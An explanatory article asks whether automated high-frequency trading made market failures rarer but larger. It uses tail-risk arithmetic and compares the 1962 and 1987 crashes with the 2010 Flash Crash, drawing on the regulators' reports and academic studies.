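# Did automating high-speed financial trading make failures rarer but larger?

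## What "rarer but larger" means and how it can be tested

In high-frequency trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures and other securities, reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second and holding each position only briefly. It developed as exchanges gradually replaced their trading floors with electronic systems and traders handed more of their decisions to software. Since about 2000, computers have taken over most trading on the major exchanges. A common claim is that automation made failures less frequent but more severe. On this view, machines removed many of the everyday errors and delays of human trading but exposed markets to occasional breakdowns that unfold too fast for anyone to stop.

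High-frequency trading is one kind of algorithmic trading, which covers any trading in which a program decides when, where or how to send orders. A pension fund that uses software to split one large purchase into hundreds of small ones is trading algorithmically. A high-frequency trader (HFT) is a firm whose programs trade very quickly and frequently for the firm's own account, and which usually ends the day with almost no holdings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, wrote in a 2010 request for public comment, *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*, that the term had no settled definition.

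### How an order book works

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. Suppose the best offers to buy a stock are for 500 shares at $19.99, 800 at $19.98 and 1,000 at $19.95. Someone who sells 2,000 shares at once gets $19.99 each for the first 500, $19.98 for the next 800 and $19.95 for the last 700. Traders call this walking the book. Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. This stock counts as liquid because the sale lowered the price by only four cents.

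If the offers at $19.98 and $19.95 are removed and the next buyers are waiting at $19.00, the same sale of 2,000 shares pushes the price down by about 5%, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

Many of the waiting offers come from market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the gap between the two prices (two cents in the example). Their main risk is trading with someone who knows more than they do. A market maker who buys from someone with early news of bad earnings ends up holding shares that are about to fall. Market makers therefore revise their prices constantly, and widen the gap or withdraw their offers when they cannot tell why everyone else is selling.

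High-frequency market makers earn little on each trade. Charles Jones (2013), in *What do we know about high-frequency trading?*, described Albert Menkveld's research on one such firm, which began trading Dutch shares on a new exchange in 2007. The firm earned €1.55 per trade from the gap between buying and selling prices and lost €0.68 per trade on the shares it held in the meantime. Its holdings typically passed through zero tens of times a day. A firm like this gives up very little by stopping for ten minutes and may lose a lot by continuing to trade. James Angel, a finance scholar, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that such firms stop trading when they detect a fault in their data feeds, and that it is rational for them to do so. That may well be true, but their withdrawal still leaves fewer orders in the book.

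### From trading floors to programs

For most of the twentieth century, market makers were people. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a "specialist" stood on the floor and managed trading in particular shares. Shares on the rival Nasdaq market switched to electronic trading earlier, but NYSE-listed shares, which made up nearly 80% of the value of the US market, traded mainly by hand until October 2006.

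Several changes pushed the work towards computers. Before 1997 the smallest allowed price step was 12.5 cents, so the gap between buying and selling prices could be no narrower than that. US exchanges finished the move to prices in cents in 2001, which cut the minimum gap to a penny. This favoured whoever could make markets most cheaply, and programs cost less than people. In 2003 the NYSE began to update its published prices automatically, a job clerks had done by hand.

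In 2005, the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules that markets applied in full from 2007. Its core is an order-routing rule, Rule 611, which requires trading venues to have procedures to prevent trades at a worse price than one displayed at another venue (SEC, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS*, 2026). The rule ended protection for prices that a person had to confirm by hand, so the rest of the market no longer had to wait for a slow trading floor.

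The effect on the NYSE was quick. In January 2005 it handled 79.1% of the trading volume in its own listed shares and took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order. By October 2009 its share had dropped to 25.1% and the time to 0.7 seconds. HFTs took over much of the market making in the same years. Estimates of their share of trading vary with the definition, and some given in opening remarks at an SEC roundtable in June 2010 were half or more. Jones cites a more careful count for 2008 and 2009, in which 26 firms that Nasdaq had identified as HFTs accounted for about 42% of its volume in large companies' shares and 17% in small ones.

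These rules are still changing. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611, arguing that markets are now fast and well connected enough not to need it. On the same day it postponed a planned change to minimum price steps from November 2026 to November 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). The changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027, according to Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026).

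### Frequency, severity and the tail

The phrase "rarer but larger" combines claims that need separate tests. One is about frequency, that there are now fewer failures per year. Another is about severity, that a failure tends to be larger when it happens. A third, stronger claim is that large failures now happen more often per year. It does not follow from the other two, because if the total number of failures falls far enough, there can be fewer large ones even though each failure is more likely to be large.

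Some arithmetic makes this clearer. Sizes of market moves and losses usually have a fat tail, which means that very large events are far more likely than under a normal, bell-shaped curve. A simple way to describe such a tail is a power law. If N failures happen per year and the smallest has size m, the yearly number larger than x is

N × (x/m)^(−a)

where a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. With an exponent of 3, doubling the size cuts the number of failures by a factor of eight; with 1.5, by a factor of only 2.8. The average size is m × a/(a − 1), provided that a is greater than 1.

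In an invented example, a market has 100 failures a year before automation, with a minimum size of 1 and a tail exponent of 3. After automation, it has 20 a year, with the same minimum size and an exponent of 1.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year | 100 | 20 |
| Average size | 1.5 | 3 |
| Expected total damage per year | 150 | 60 |
| Failures above size 10, per year | 0.1 | 0.63 |
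| Failures above size 100, per year | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Share of damage from failures above size 10 | 1% | 32% |

Failures are now a fifth as frequent and twice as large on average, so expected damage has fallen by more than half. But failures above size 10, which used to come once in ten years, now come about once in nineteen months. The yearly number of failures above size x was 100 × x^(−3) before automation and is 20 × x^(−1.5) after it. The two are equal at a size of about 2.9, where each gives about four failures a year. The automated market has fewer failures above any threshold lower than that, and more above any higher threshold.

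Whether this is an improvement depends on who bears the losses. An investor who spreads money over many years and many shares is better off, because total damage is what matters to them, but a firm that can survive a loss of 5 and not one of 10 is about six times worse off.

The result also depends on how much fatter the tail becomes. If the exponent falls only to 2.5, a failure is still three times as likely as before to exceed size 10, but the yearly number of such failures drops from 0.1 to 0.06. Failures become more frequent than before only at thresholds above size 25. A researcher who checked thresholds only up to size 20 would find fewer failures at each one and could miss the reversal.

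At exponents of 1 or below, the average size is infinite, and the running average of past events keeps climbing as larger ones arrive. In *Crashes and high frequency trading* (2011), a review commissioned for a UK government Foresight project, Sornette and von der Becke cite an exponent of 0.7 for the number of identity thefts per computer security incident. This cybercrime figure can't be applied to trading, but it gives an idea of how extreme the losses from computer systems can be.

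### What counts as a failure

Size means different things for different failures, and at least three kinds need separate treatment.

The failure with the smallest scope is a price breakdown in one share. Its size is how far the price falls or spikes. A natural unit for counting these breakdowns is the jump, a price change over a short interval that is several times larger than the share's recent normal movement. If the claim is right, a typical share should have fewer jumps per year than it had under human market makers, but the jumps should be larger.

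A disruption across many assets needs a second measure, breadth, which is the number of securities that jump in the same interval. Programs that trade futures, funds and shares against each other keep prices in line on ordinary days, but they can also spread a shock from one market to the next. If the claim is right, there should be fewer market-wide disruptions, but each should involve more securities or a deeper fall. The usual example of such a disruption is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010.

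A loss at one firm is best measured in money relative to the firm's capital, because market prices may barely move while the firm goes under. A clerk who mistypes an order makes one bad trade, whereas a faulty program can repeat the mistake until someone turns it off. If the claim is right, program errors should be rarer than human ones but lose more money each time. In February 2010 a program at Infinium Capital Management sent 2,000 to 3,000 orders a second into the oil futures market and lost about $1 million within seconds, according to a Reuters account quoted by Sornette and von der Becke. Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 was several hundred times larger.

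These answers may differ. For example, automation could have made breakdowns in single shares milder but firms' losses worse, and a single tail exponent for all "trading failures" would hide both changes.

### Why the record is hard to read

The largest events matter most to the claim, and there are very few of them. In the invented example, the automated market has two hundred times as many failures above size 100 as the old one. If failures arrive independently, there is still about a two-in-three chance that twenty years of automated trading would pass without one, and an observer would then see no difference between the two markets. Researchers can count thousands of moderately large price moves in single shares, but to draw conclusions about the largest events from these counts, they have to assume that the same power law holds up to the largest sizes.

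Markets also grew, so whether failures became rarer can depend on whether they are counted per year or per trade. According to the SEC, daily trades in NYSE-listed shares rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in 2009. If the number of failures per year had stayed constant over that period, failures per trade would have fallen to less than a seventh of their 2005 level.

Better detection also distorts the comparison. Old price records give times only to the nearest minute, so they cannot show a fall that began and ended within a second. Suppose the "before" market stays the same, but observers can now detect failures half the size of the smallest they could detect previously. If the same power law holds at those sizes, the count rises from 100 to 800 a year and the average size halves. Better instruments therefore make failures look more common and smaller, the reverse of the claim.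 Finding fewer failures despite this effect is fairly strong evidence that they became rarer, while a researcher who finds more must first rule out better detection as the cause.

The hardest obstacle is that much else changed along with speed. Within about a decade, price steps, routing rules and competition between exchanges all changed, the 2008 financial crisis hit, and automatic trading halts in single shares began in June 2010. Some researchers get around this by studying changes that reached different shares at different times. When the NYSE introduced its automatic price updates in 2003, it started with a few shares and added others in waves, so Terrence Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld could compare shares that already had the new system with shares still waiting for it. Algorithmic trading increased, and trading costs fell for large companies' shares. Jones reviews several such studies,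 and almost all of them show better liquidity after a change that helped fast traders. But they measure ordinary trading conditions, so they can't rule out that markets became worse on the rare days when everybody wants to sell.

### The opposing expectations

Sornette and von der Becke expected high-speed trading to bring more crashes. Their simplest argument assumes that the market behaves as it used to, only faster. If one second of high-frequency trading corresponds to one day of trading in 1962, then a crash that came once a year in 1962 would come about every four minutes. They call this reasoning naïve themselves, and it is, since recoveries would speed up along with crashes. Their more serious argument is that programs that adapt to recent prices tend to settle on similar strategies, so they buy together and sell together, and each round of selling sets off the next. They expected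 frequent crashes in single shares with little wider effect and rarer, larger ones in connected markets, and thought that much larger "system failures" were conceivable. They conceded that although the data firm Nanex had found thousands of very brief price collapses in single shares, these had not become more frequent over time.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, quoted in the same review, suggested in 2011 that "thinner technological slices may make for fatter market tails". This is a claim about how severe crashes become, not how common.

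Jones saw nothing unusually destabilizing in high-frequency trading, even in extreme conditions. Most of its strategies are old ones that computers carry out more cheaply, and human market makers also withdrew or sold when markets fell sharply in 1962 and 1987. Those precedents are real, but the paper's funding is a reason to check its argument with some care, because it was supported by a grant from Citadel LLC, an investment firm with an affiliate that is a large electronic market maker.

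Neither side holds that failures became rarer but larger. Sornette and von der Becke expected more crashes, perhaps larger ones as well, while Jones saw improvement on ordinary days and no special danger on bad ones. The popular claim combines the optimists' view of frequency with the pessimists' view of severity. The evidence on both sides was also weak on the most important points. Much of the case for more crashes relied on models and analogies, and Jones's best studies did not measure extremes. The older crashes show that a market can break down without fast computers, but not whether fast computers changed the odds or depth of a crash. Answering that requires knowing how far and how quickly prices fell in 1962 and 1987, and what the people on the trading floor did.

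## Crashes before high-speed trading: 1962 and 1987

When share prices collapsed in May 1962, people handled every order on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. By the crash of October 1987, computers carried many orders to the floor, and some large investors used computers to calculate how much to sell, but people on the floor still set prices. High-frequency trading did not exist in either year, so these crashes give an idea of how badly a market can fail without it.

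### May 1962

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had already dropped 16% from its December peak when trading opened on Monday 28 May 1962. It lost another 5.7% that day and kept falling on Tuesday morning. It began to rise around noon, and by the close it had regained 84% of the two-day loss. After a holiday on Wednesday, it ended Thursday slightly above its level before the crash. These figures come from the SEC's *The Market Break of May 1962* (1963), part of a study of securities markets that Congress had ordered. The SEC's staff could not identify a cause and found no evidence of manipulation.

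Investors away from the floor followed prices on the ticker tape, a paper strip listing each trade, and the tape could not keep up. Monday's last trade appeared at 5:58 p.m., nearly two and a half hours after the market closed. At 1 p.m. on Tuesday the tape still showed the Dow down about 14 points when it was actually up about 8, so anyone who sold because of the tape was reacting to a fall that had already ended.

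Some of the selling was automatic, even without computers. About 8% of the public's sell orders on Monday were stop orders, which customers place in advance to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale could push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. A specialist told the SEC that these orders, "as much as anything, were responsible for the decline". But he had an obvious interest in blaming something other than specialists, and 70% of sell orders were ordinary instructions to sell at whatever price was available.

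Specialists had a privileged view of the waiting orders in their shares, and in return the exchange expected them to buy when others were selling. In its chapter on their work, the SEC (1963) found that they had cut their holdings by a third in the five months before the crash. On 28 May they bought 206,400 more shares than they sold, only 2.1% of the day's volume. On a comparable day in September 1955, when the Dow fell 6.5% after President Eisenhower's heart attack, their net purchases were 7.6% of volume.

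On 28 May, specialists in the 30 Dow stocks bought 11,400 shares on balance in the first hour but sold 13,600 on balance between 2 and 3 p.m., while prices were still falling. The total for the day does not show this change. When the SEC asked the IBM specialist why he held so few shares during the crash, he answered, "Well, self-preservation." Specialists' behavior varied a good deal, however. According to Time's *Wall Street* (1963), those in General Motors and Brunswick cushioned the slide, while those in IBM and AT&T did not.

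Very little selling was enough to sharply lower the price of a single stock. Columbus and Southern Ohio Electric, a utility, had just announced higher earnings. On Tuesday morning its price fell from $57.50 to $39.50 in 99 minutes, on trades of 4,300 shares out of about 2.8 million. The specialist firm bought 4,100 of those shares, but almost always 100 at a time, and each time at a price half a dollar or a dollar lower. The stock closed at $49.50 and opened at $60 on the next trading day.

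All of the firm's trades that day counted as stabilizing under the exchange's own test. The SEC (1963) thought that bids for 200 shares instead of 100 would probably have made the fall much smaller. The episode was slower than the "mini flash crashes" of later years, in which a single stock's price collapses and recovers within seconds, but otherwise resembled them.

### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of 1929. Including the three trading days before it, the loss came to 31%, or about $1 trillion in the value of US shares. The main account is the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady report after the task force's chairman, Nicholas Brady. The report traced the start of the slide to poor trade figures and a tax bill aimed at corporate takeovers. Most of its analysis concerns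 what turned that slide into a crash, above all a strategy called portfolio insurance.

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule that pension funds and other large investors used to stay in a rising market while limiting their losses in a falling one. A computer model calculated how much of a fund to keep in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market, with less in shares as the market fell. Under a typical model, a fund was supposed to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after prices had fallen by 10%.

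Selling hundreds of different shares is slow and costly, so most managers sold index futures in Chicago instead. These contracts track the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares. When share prices fall, a fund that has sold futures gains roughly as much on them as it loses on its shares. Heavy selling pushed the futures price below the value of the shares in the index. Index arbitrageurs, traders who profit from such gaps, then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares in New York. Share prices fell, and managers following the models had to sell more.

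Whether such a loop dies out depends on how far each round of selling moves prices. The task force estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of assets. At the lower figure, selling 20% of these assets after a 10% fall means about $1.2 billion of sales for every 1% fall in the market. If sales of this size lower prices by 0.5%, an initial fall of 1% causes a further fall of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, and the total approaches 2%. If they lower prices by 1%, each round is as large as the one before, and the fall continues until other buyers step in.

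According to their models, the funds should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday 16 October, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that the rest was coming and sold ahead of it. On Monday the portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and nearly $2 billion of shares, together about a seventh of the $41 billion traded in the two markets. Index arbitrageurs passed another $1.7 billion of selling from futures to shares. A few mutual funds, whose customers were withdrawing money, sold about $900 million of shares.

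People still carried out much of this. The model recommended a sale, and fund managers decided how to make it. One institution sold shares directly from about 10:30 a.m. to about 2 p.m., in 13 batches of just under $100 million each. Traders on the Chicago floor executed the futures orders. In New York, even orders sent through DOT, the exchange's electronic delivery system, came out of a mechanical printer at the trading post. The task force estimated that portfolio insurers' formulas dictated $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the whole episode, but the insurers sold only a small fraction of that. A fully automatic version of the strategy might have tried to sell the rest.

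The printers could not keep up either. After about 2 p.m. on Monday, delays in DOT made arbitrage too risky, and many arbitrageurs stopped. This reduced some of the selling of shares, but also some of the buying of futures. Futures fell far below the value of the shares, which discouraged people who might have bought shares, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes.

On Tuesday shares opened sharply higher, but futures then fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. False rumors spread that clearinghouses, the institutions that guarantee trades, were about to fail. Prices recovered after the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading for 50 minutes and large companies said they would buy back their own shares. The Federal Reserve had promised that morning to supply the financial system with cash.

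Investigators disagreed about how much portfolio insurance was to blame. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, pointed to a mix of economic, political, psychological and trading factors in *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988). London shares were down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. This suggests the loop made the fall worse but did not start it.

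Market makers again gave limited help. New York specialists bought almost $486 million more than they sold on Monday, about 2.3% of the value traded and very close to the 1962 share. They bought heavily in the first 90 minutes and less in the final hour, when prices were falling faster. In a sample of 50 large companies, 30% of specialists sold more than they bought on Monday and 82% did on Tuesday. Tuesday's figure overstates the problem because many of them were selling into that day's early rise, as they were supposed to. A better measure is whether specialists reinforced price movements. Among 31 shares for which the task force had detailed records, they generally did so in 26% on Monday and 39% on Tuesday.

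Off the exchange, some dealers stopped answering their telephones, and 18 of the 50 largest stayed out of the automatic system for small orders on Tuesday. Chicago's floor traders bought as prices fell until about 2:30 p.m. on Monday and then stopped. They seem to have had little choice. New York's specialists began Monday with at most $3 billion of buying power, and investors sold $21 billion of shares that day.

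### How the two crashes compare

| | May 1962 | October 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the Dow on the worst day | 5.7% | 22.6% |
| Fall from Friday's close to the low | 7.9% | about 24% |
| Time of the low | Tuesday, around noon | Tuesday, around 12:30 p.m. |
| Breadth | 1,212 of 1,544 New York issues closed lower on Monday | Shares, index futures and options all disrupted |
| Example of a fall abroad on the next day | London, 6.7% | Tokyo, just under 15% |
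| Recovery | Complete by Thursday | A fifth of Monday's loss on Tuesday, a third to a half by late 1987 |
| Specialists' net buying on the worst day | 2.1% of volume | 2.3% of value traded |

Both declines took about a day and a half from Monday's opening, but the 1987 decline was three times as deep, and the two ended differently. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, the Wall Street Journal columnist Jason Zweig called the 1962 episode a "flash crash" too (*Back to the Future*, 2010). The name fits fairly well, since the market recovered most of the loss within one afternoon and nobody found news to explain the drop. But within a month the Dow was below its crash low, and it did not get back near its old peak until May 1963.

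Much of the 1987 fall lasted for the rest of that year, so investors had probably decided that shares were worth less. But the Dow also lost 11.2% in Monday's final hour and then opened 12.1% higher on Tuesday. American companies are unlikely to have changed that much and back overnight, so brief reversals like this are a better sign of a market breaking down than Monday's total fall of 22.6%.

### What two cases can settle

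The crashes of 1962 and 1987 contradict some arguments against high-speed trading. People set every price then, yet markets still fell very far, and shares fell and rebounded for no apparent reason. Investors sold by fixed rules, using stop orders in 1962 and portfolio insurance in 1987. Human market makers sold into falling prices or stopped trading, even though New York's specialists had a duty to keep markets orderly, which HFTs generally lack. Automatic selling and the withdrawal of market makers in a later crash are therefore not enough to show that fast computers caused it.

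But two crashes are too few to give a reliable estimate of frequency. Even if they were the only crashes of their kind in the forty years before 2000, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from one in about 165 years to one in five or six. The market had also fallen by a larger percentage than in May 1962 on 23 earlier days since 1927, including one in September 1955. People remember 1962 partly because its 35-point drop was the second largest in points up to then, and a list of famous crashes is a poor sample for estimating a rate.

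Severity is also hard to compare. The market fell four times as far on the worst day of the 1987 crash as on the worst day of the 1962 crash, so a later crash would have to be extraordinary to fall outside the range seen before high-speed trading. Exchanges also adopted market-wide circuit breakers after 1987, so later crashes happened under different rules.

### If 1987 counts as automated

One could reasonably object to treating 1987 as a human crash, because portfolio insurers used computer models to determine how much to sell, and DOT carried orders for baskets of shares to the floor. Arbitrage and other basket sales made up almost 20% of New York's sales on 19 October. None of this was high-frequency trading, but some of it was close to algorithmic trading.

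If 1987 is counted as an automated crash, the deepest one-day fall happened under automation, and the years before it start to fit the "rarer but larger" pattern. Gould (1988), then a senior Treasury official, testified that daily price swings had been moderate to low from 1983 to 1986, while trading in index futures was growing rapidly. If the claim were true, we would expect a few calm years followed by a record crash, but we would also often see that by chance when large crashes are decades apart.

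The crash of 1929 weakens this reading further. The Dow fell 12.8% on 28 October 1929 and 11.7% the next day, a total of 23%, which is almost exactly the loss of 19 October 1987. A market without computers had already fallen as far, although the 1987 fall took one day instead of two.

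## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in about five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next twenty. No news explained either move. The main account is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The agencies released it on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Unless another source is named, the sequence below comes from *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (MarketWatch, 2010), a lightly edited version of the report's summary.

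### The fall in futures

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled traders since the morning, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was already down about 2.5%. Buyers were also becoming scarce in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades electronically in Chicago. The value of the buy orders waiting in its order book fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

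At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010). The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly this used up the order.

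HFTs were among the first buyers, and together they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. From 2:41 through 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these. Index arbitrageurs also bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. As in 1987, their trades carried the selling from Chicago to New York. Over those four minutes the E-mini and SPY each fell about 3%.

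In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., HFTs traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7%. By the end, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The selling program alone had sold that many every 23 seconds, on average, since it started.

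At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that this pause applies when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts. When the E-mini reopened, its price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 p.m. it was almost back to its level before the plunge.

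### The collapse in single shares and funds

Many individual securities kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Market makers' systems had automatically paused trading when prices moved past preset limits, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They told regulators that they did not know whether the prices on their screens were real, or whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. They also worried that exchanges would later cancel some of the day's trades. If a firm bought shares at $10 and resold them at $12, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe shares it did not have.

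Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and many stopped trading altogether. A few went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of their securities. Dealers who usually filled small investors' orders themselves began sending those orders to the exchanges, where hardly any buyers were left.

The most extreme prices came from "stub quotes". Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, and those who didn't want to trade met this duty with prices far from the market, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Nobody expected to trade at these prices, but once every serious order had gone, they were the best available. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from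 $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold baskets of securities and trade like shares, were hit especially hard. More than a quarter of them briefly lost over half of their 2 p.m. price, according to the SEC.

Many of the sell orders came from small investors who had placed stop orders, which had also added to the selling in 1962. Columbus and Southern Ohio Electric took 99 minutes to lose 31% that year, while Accenture lost nearly all its value in three minutes. But a stub quote is hardly anyone's estimate of what a company is worth, so the one-cent price reflected a quoting rule more than a change in investors' opinions.

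### The cancelled trades

That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. if their prices differed by at least 60% from the last price at or before 2:40. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities met this test. An early SEC count was 286 securities. Several options exchanges cancelled some of their trades the next day.

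The 60% cutoff was harsh on investors whose trades fell just short of it. Suppose a share cost $40 at 2:40 p.m. An investor whose stop order sold it for $15 got the share back, because that price was 62.5% below $40. If the order sold it for $17, which is 57.5% below, the sale stood and the investor lost $23 a share. Many firms complained to the regulators about the 60% threshold and about how opaquely the exchanges had applied it.

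The cancellations also affect how severe the crash appears in price data. Price histories that exclude the cancelled trades omit the day's most extreme prices, while those that include them show losses that the exchanges reversed within hours.

### How volume fed the selling program

Tying sales to volume is usually cautious, because a seller who never accounts for more than 9% of trading should not overwhelm a market, and heavy trading normally means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, volume rose while buyers were disappearing, because HFTs were reselling contracts to each other. The program used volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, so these resales made it sell faster.

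A simple model shows when this becomes dangerous. Let B be the number of contracts per minute that would trade without the program, and let k be the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, counting the sale itself. The volume V in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09 × k × V(t − 1)

and, if k is small enough, it settles at B/(1 − 0.09k). If buyers keep what they buy, k is 1 and volume rises by only 10%. If each contract changes hands five times, volume rises by 82%, and if it changes hands ten times, volume rises tenfold. Above about eleven, there is no resting point, and the program sells faster every minute until it has nothing left to sell. Portfolio insurance in 1987 had a similar loop, but it ran through prices, so a recovery would have slowed the selling. This program would have sold just as quickly in a rising market.

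The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51 p.m., or nearly 7,000 a minute, while prices were rising. So fast selling alone can't explain the crash. The market absorbed the program's heaviest sales once buyers had come back, so a good explanation also has to include why they left.

The regulators' best evidence against the program is a comparison with an earlier sale. Within the previous twelve months, the same company had sold at least as many E-minis in one day, using manual trading and several algorithms that took price and time into account as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the company sold them about fifteen times as fast. This comparison is better than most because the seller and the size were the same. However, both the method and the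 state of the market had changed, and one pair of sales can't separate their effects.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors who were reducing their positions sold a net total of over 80,000 contracts, of which the program sold 35,000. Investors building up positions bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of 30,000. Without the program's sales, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales. This supports the regulators' view only roughly, since some of those buyers came in only because the price had fallen.

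### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides, so they could classify more than 15,000 accounts by how each one traded rather than by what the firms called themselves. To count as a short-term intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, end its days with a position averaging no more than 5% of its daily volume, and stay close to that position throughout the day. They labelled the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. About 190 Market Makers traded on a typical day. Because the classification used only the three days before the crash, an account that traded differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

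On the first three days, the 16 accounts made up 34% of trading volume. On 6 May, when volume more than doubled, their share was 29%. Over the four days, their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of the Market Makers never exceeded 1,500. Together, the two groups could therefore take on less than a fifth of the 30,000-contract gap. Most of the rest went to traders who were probably selling shares in New York at the same time.

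To check whether HFTs changed their behavior, the researchers related each second's change in holdings to the holdings a second earlier and to price changes over the latest 20 seconds. They then tested whether this relationship was different during the crash. They detected no difference for HFTs while prices were falling. The relationship did change for the Market Makers, and the regulators also reported that fewer of them were active.

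According to this finding, HFTs did not suddenly change strategy, but that doesn't make them harmless. On ordinary days they bought when prices were rising and sold when prices were falling, over periods of a few seconds, while the Market Makers did the opposite. HFTs did about 34% of the selling into waiting buy orders overall, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the best buying price dropped. They were good at selling just before a fall, and they traded in much the same way on 6 May. Such trading costs slower traders a fraction of a cent on the dollar in a calm market, but when there are almost no buyers, it adds to the selling at the worst time.

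The data are also limited to completed trades, so they can't show whether HFTs withdrew their waiting orders. The disappearance of such orders made the last 15 seconds so violent. The study doesn't independently support the regulators' account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators had based part of their description of the E-mini on an early version of the paper.

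### Competing explanations

An alternative explanation puts more weight on the link between markets. Menkveld (2017) explains that if arbitrageurs stop passing heavy selling in Chicago on to other markets, the seller has to rely on local buyers alone. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) use Waddell & Reed's own trading records to offer what they call "suggestive evidence" that this happened on 6 May. They also found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at whatever price is available. This contradicts the data firm Nanex's argument that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers.

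They date the break to about 2:44:27 p.m., when prices for the same index in different markets stopped matching. By then the E-mini had been falling steeply for more than three minutes, so the break can't have started the crash, but it could explain why the last part of the fall was the steepest. The break was also expensive for the seller. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the program sold most of its contracts after the break, and the E-mini recovered more slowly than SPY.

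Aldrich and colleagues also tested the link using every change to the order books. Normally, when the E-mini's price moved, orders for SPY on Nasdaq adjusted seven or eight milliseconds later. They found that this reaction continued until the five-second pause and then vanished until about 2:55 p.m. So traders in New York were still following Chicago's prices when the arbitrage failed. The researchers guess that arbitrageurs had reached the position limits set by their clearing firms, after buying E-minis and selling SPY for several minutes in a market that moved only one way. The largest price gaps, of five index points or more, came after the pause, during the recovery.

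Broken links between trading venues may also help explain why only some securities collapsed. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, found that securities whose trading was split among more venues tended to have more extreme price moves. ETFs whose trading was unusually scattered were more likely to fall to stub quotes. This is a correlation across securities on a single day, and it concerns the second collapse more than the first.

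David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) looked for a warning sign in the trading before the crash. They measured how one-sided trading was by comparing buying with selling over successive blocks of volume. Very one-sided trading is "toxic" for market makers because it may come from better-informed traders. Kirilenko and colleagues summarize the result as abnormal toxicity in the hours leading up to the crash. That fits the gradual loss of buyers since the morning. But a useful warning measure would also have to stay low on days when nothing happened, and a study of one day can't show that.

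The most publicized explanation came in 2015, when the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of helping to cause the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. His program typically added 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh best selling prices in the E-mini's order book. These 2,400 contracts made sellers look more numerous than they were, which might have frightened buyers away.

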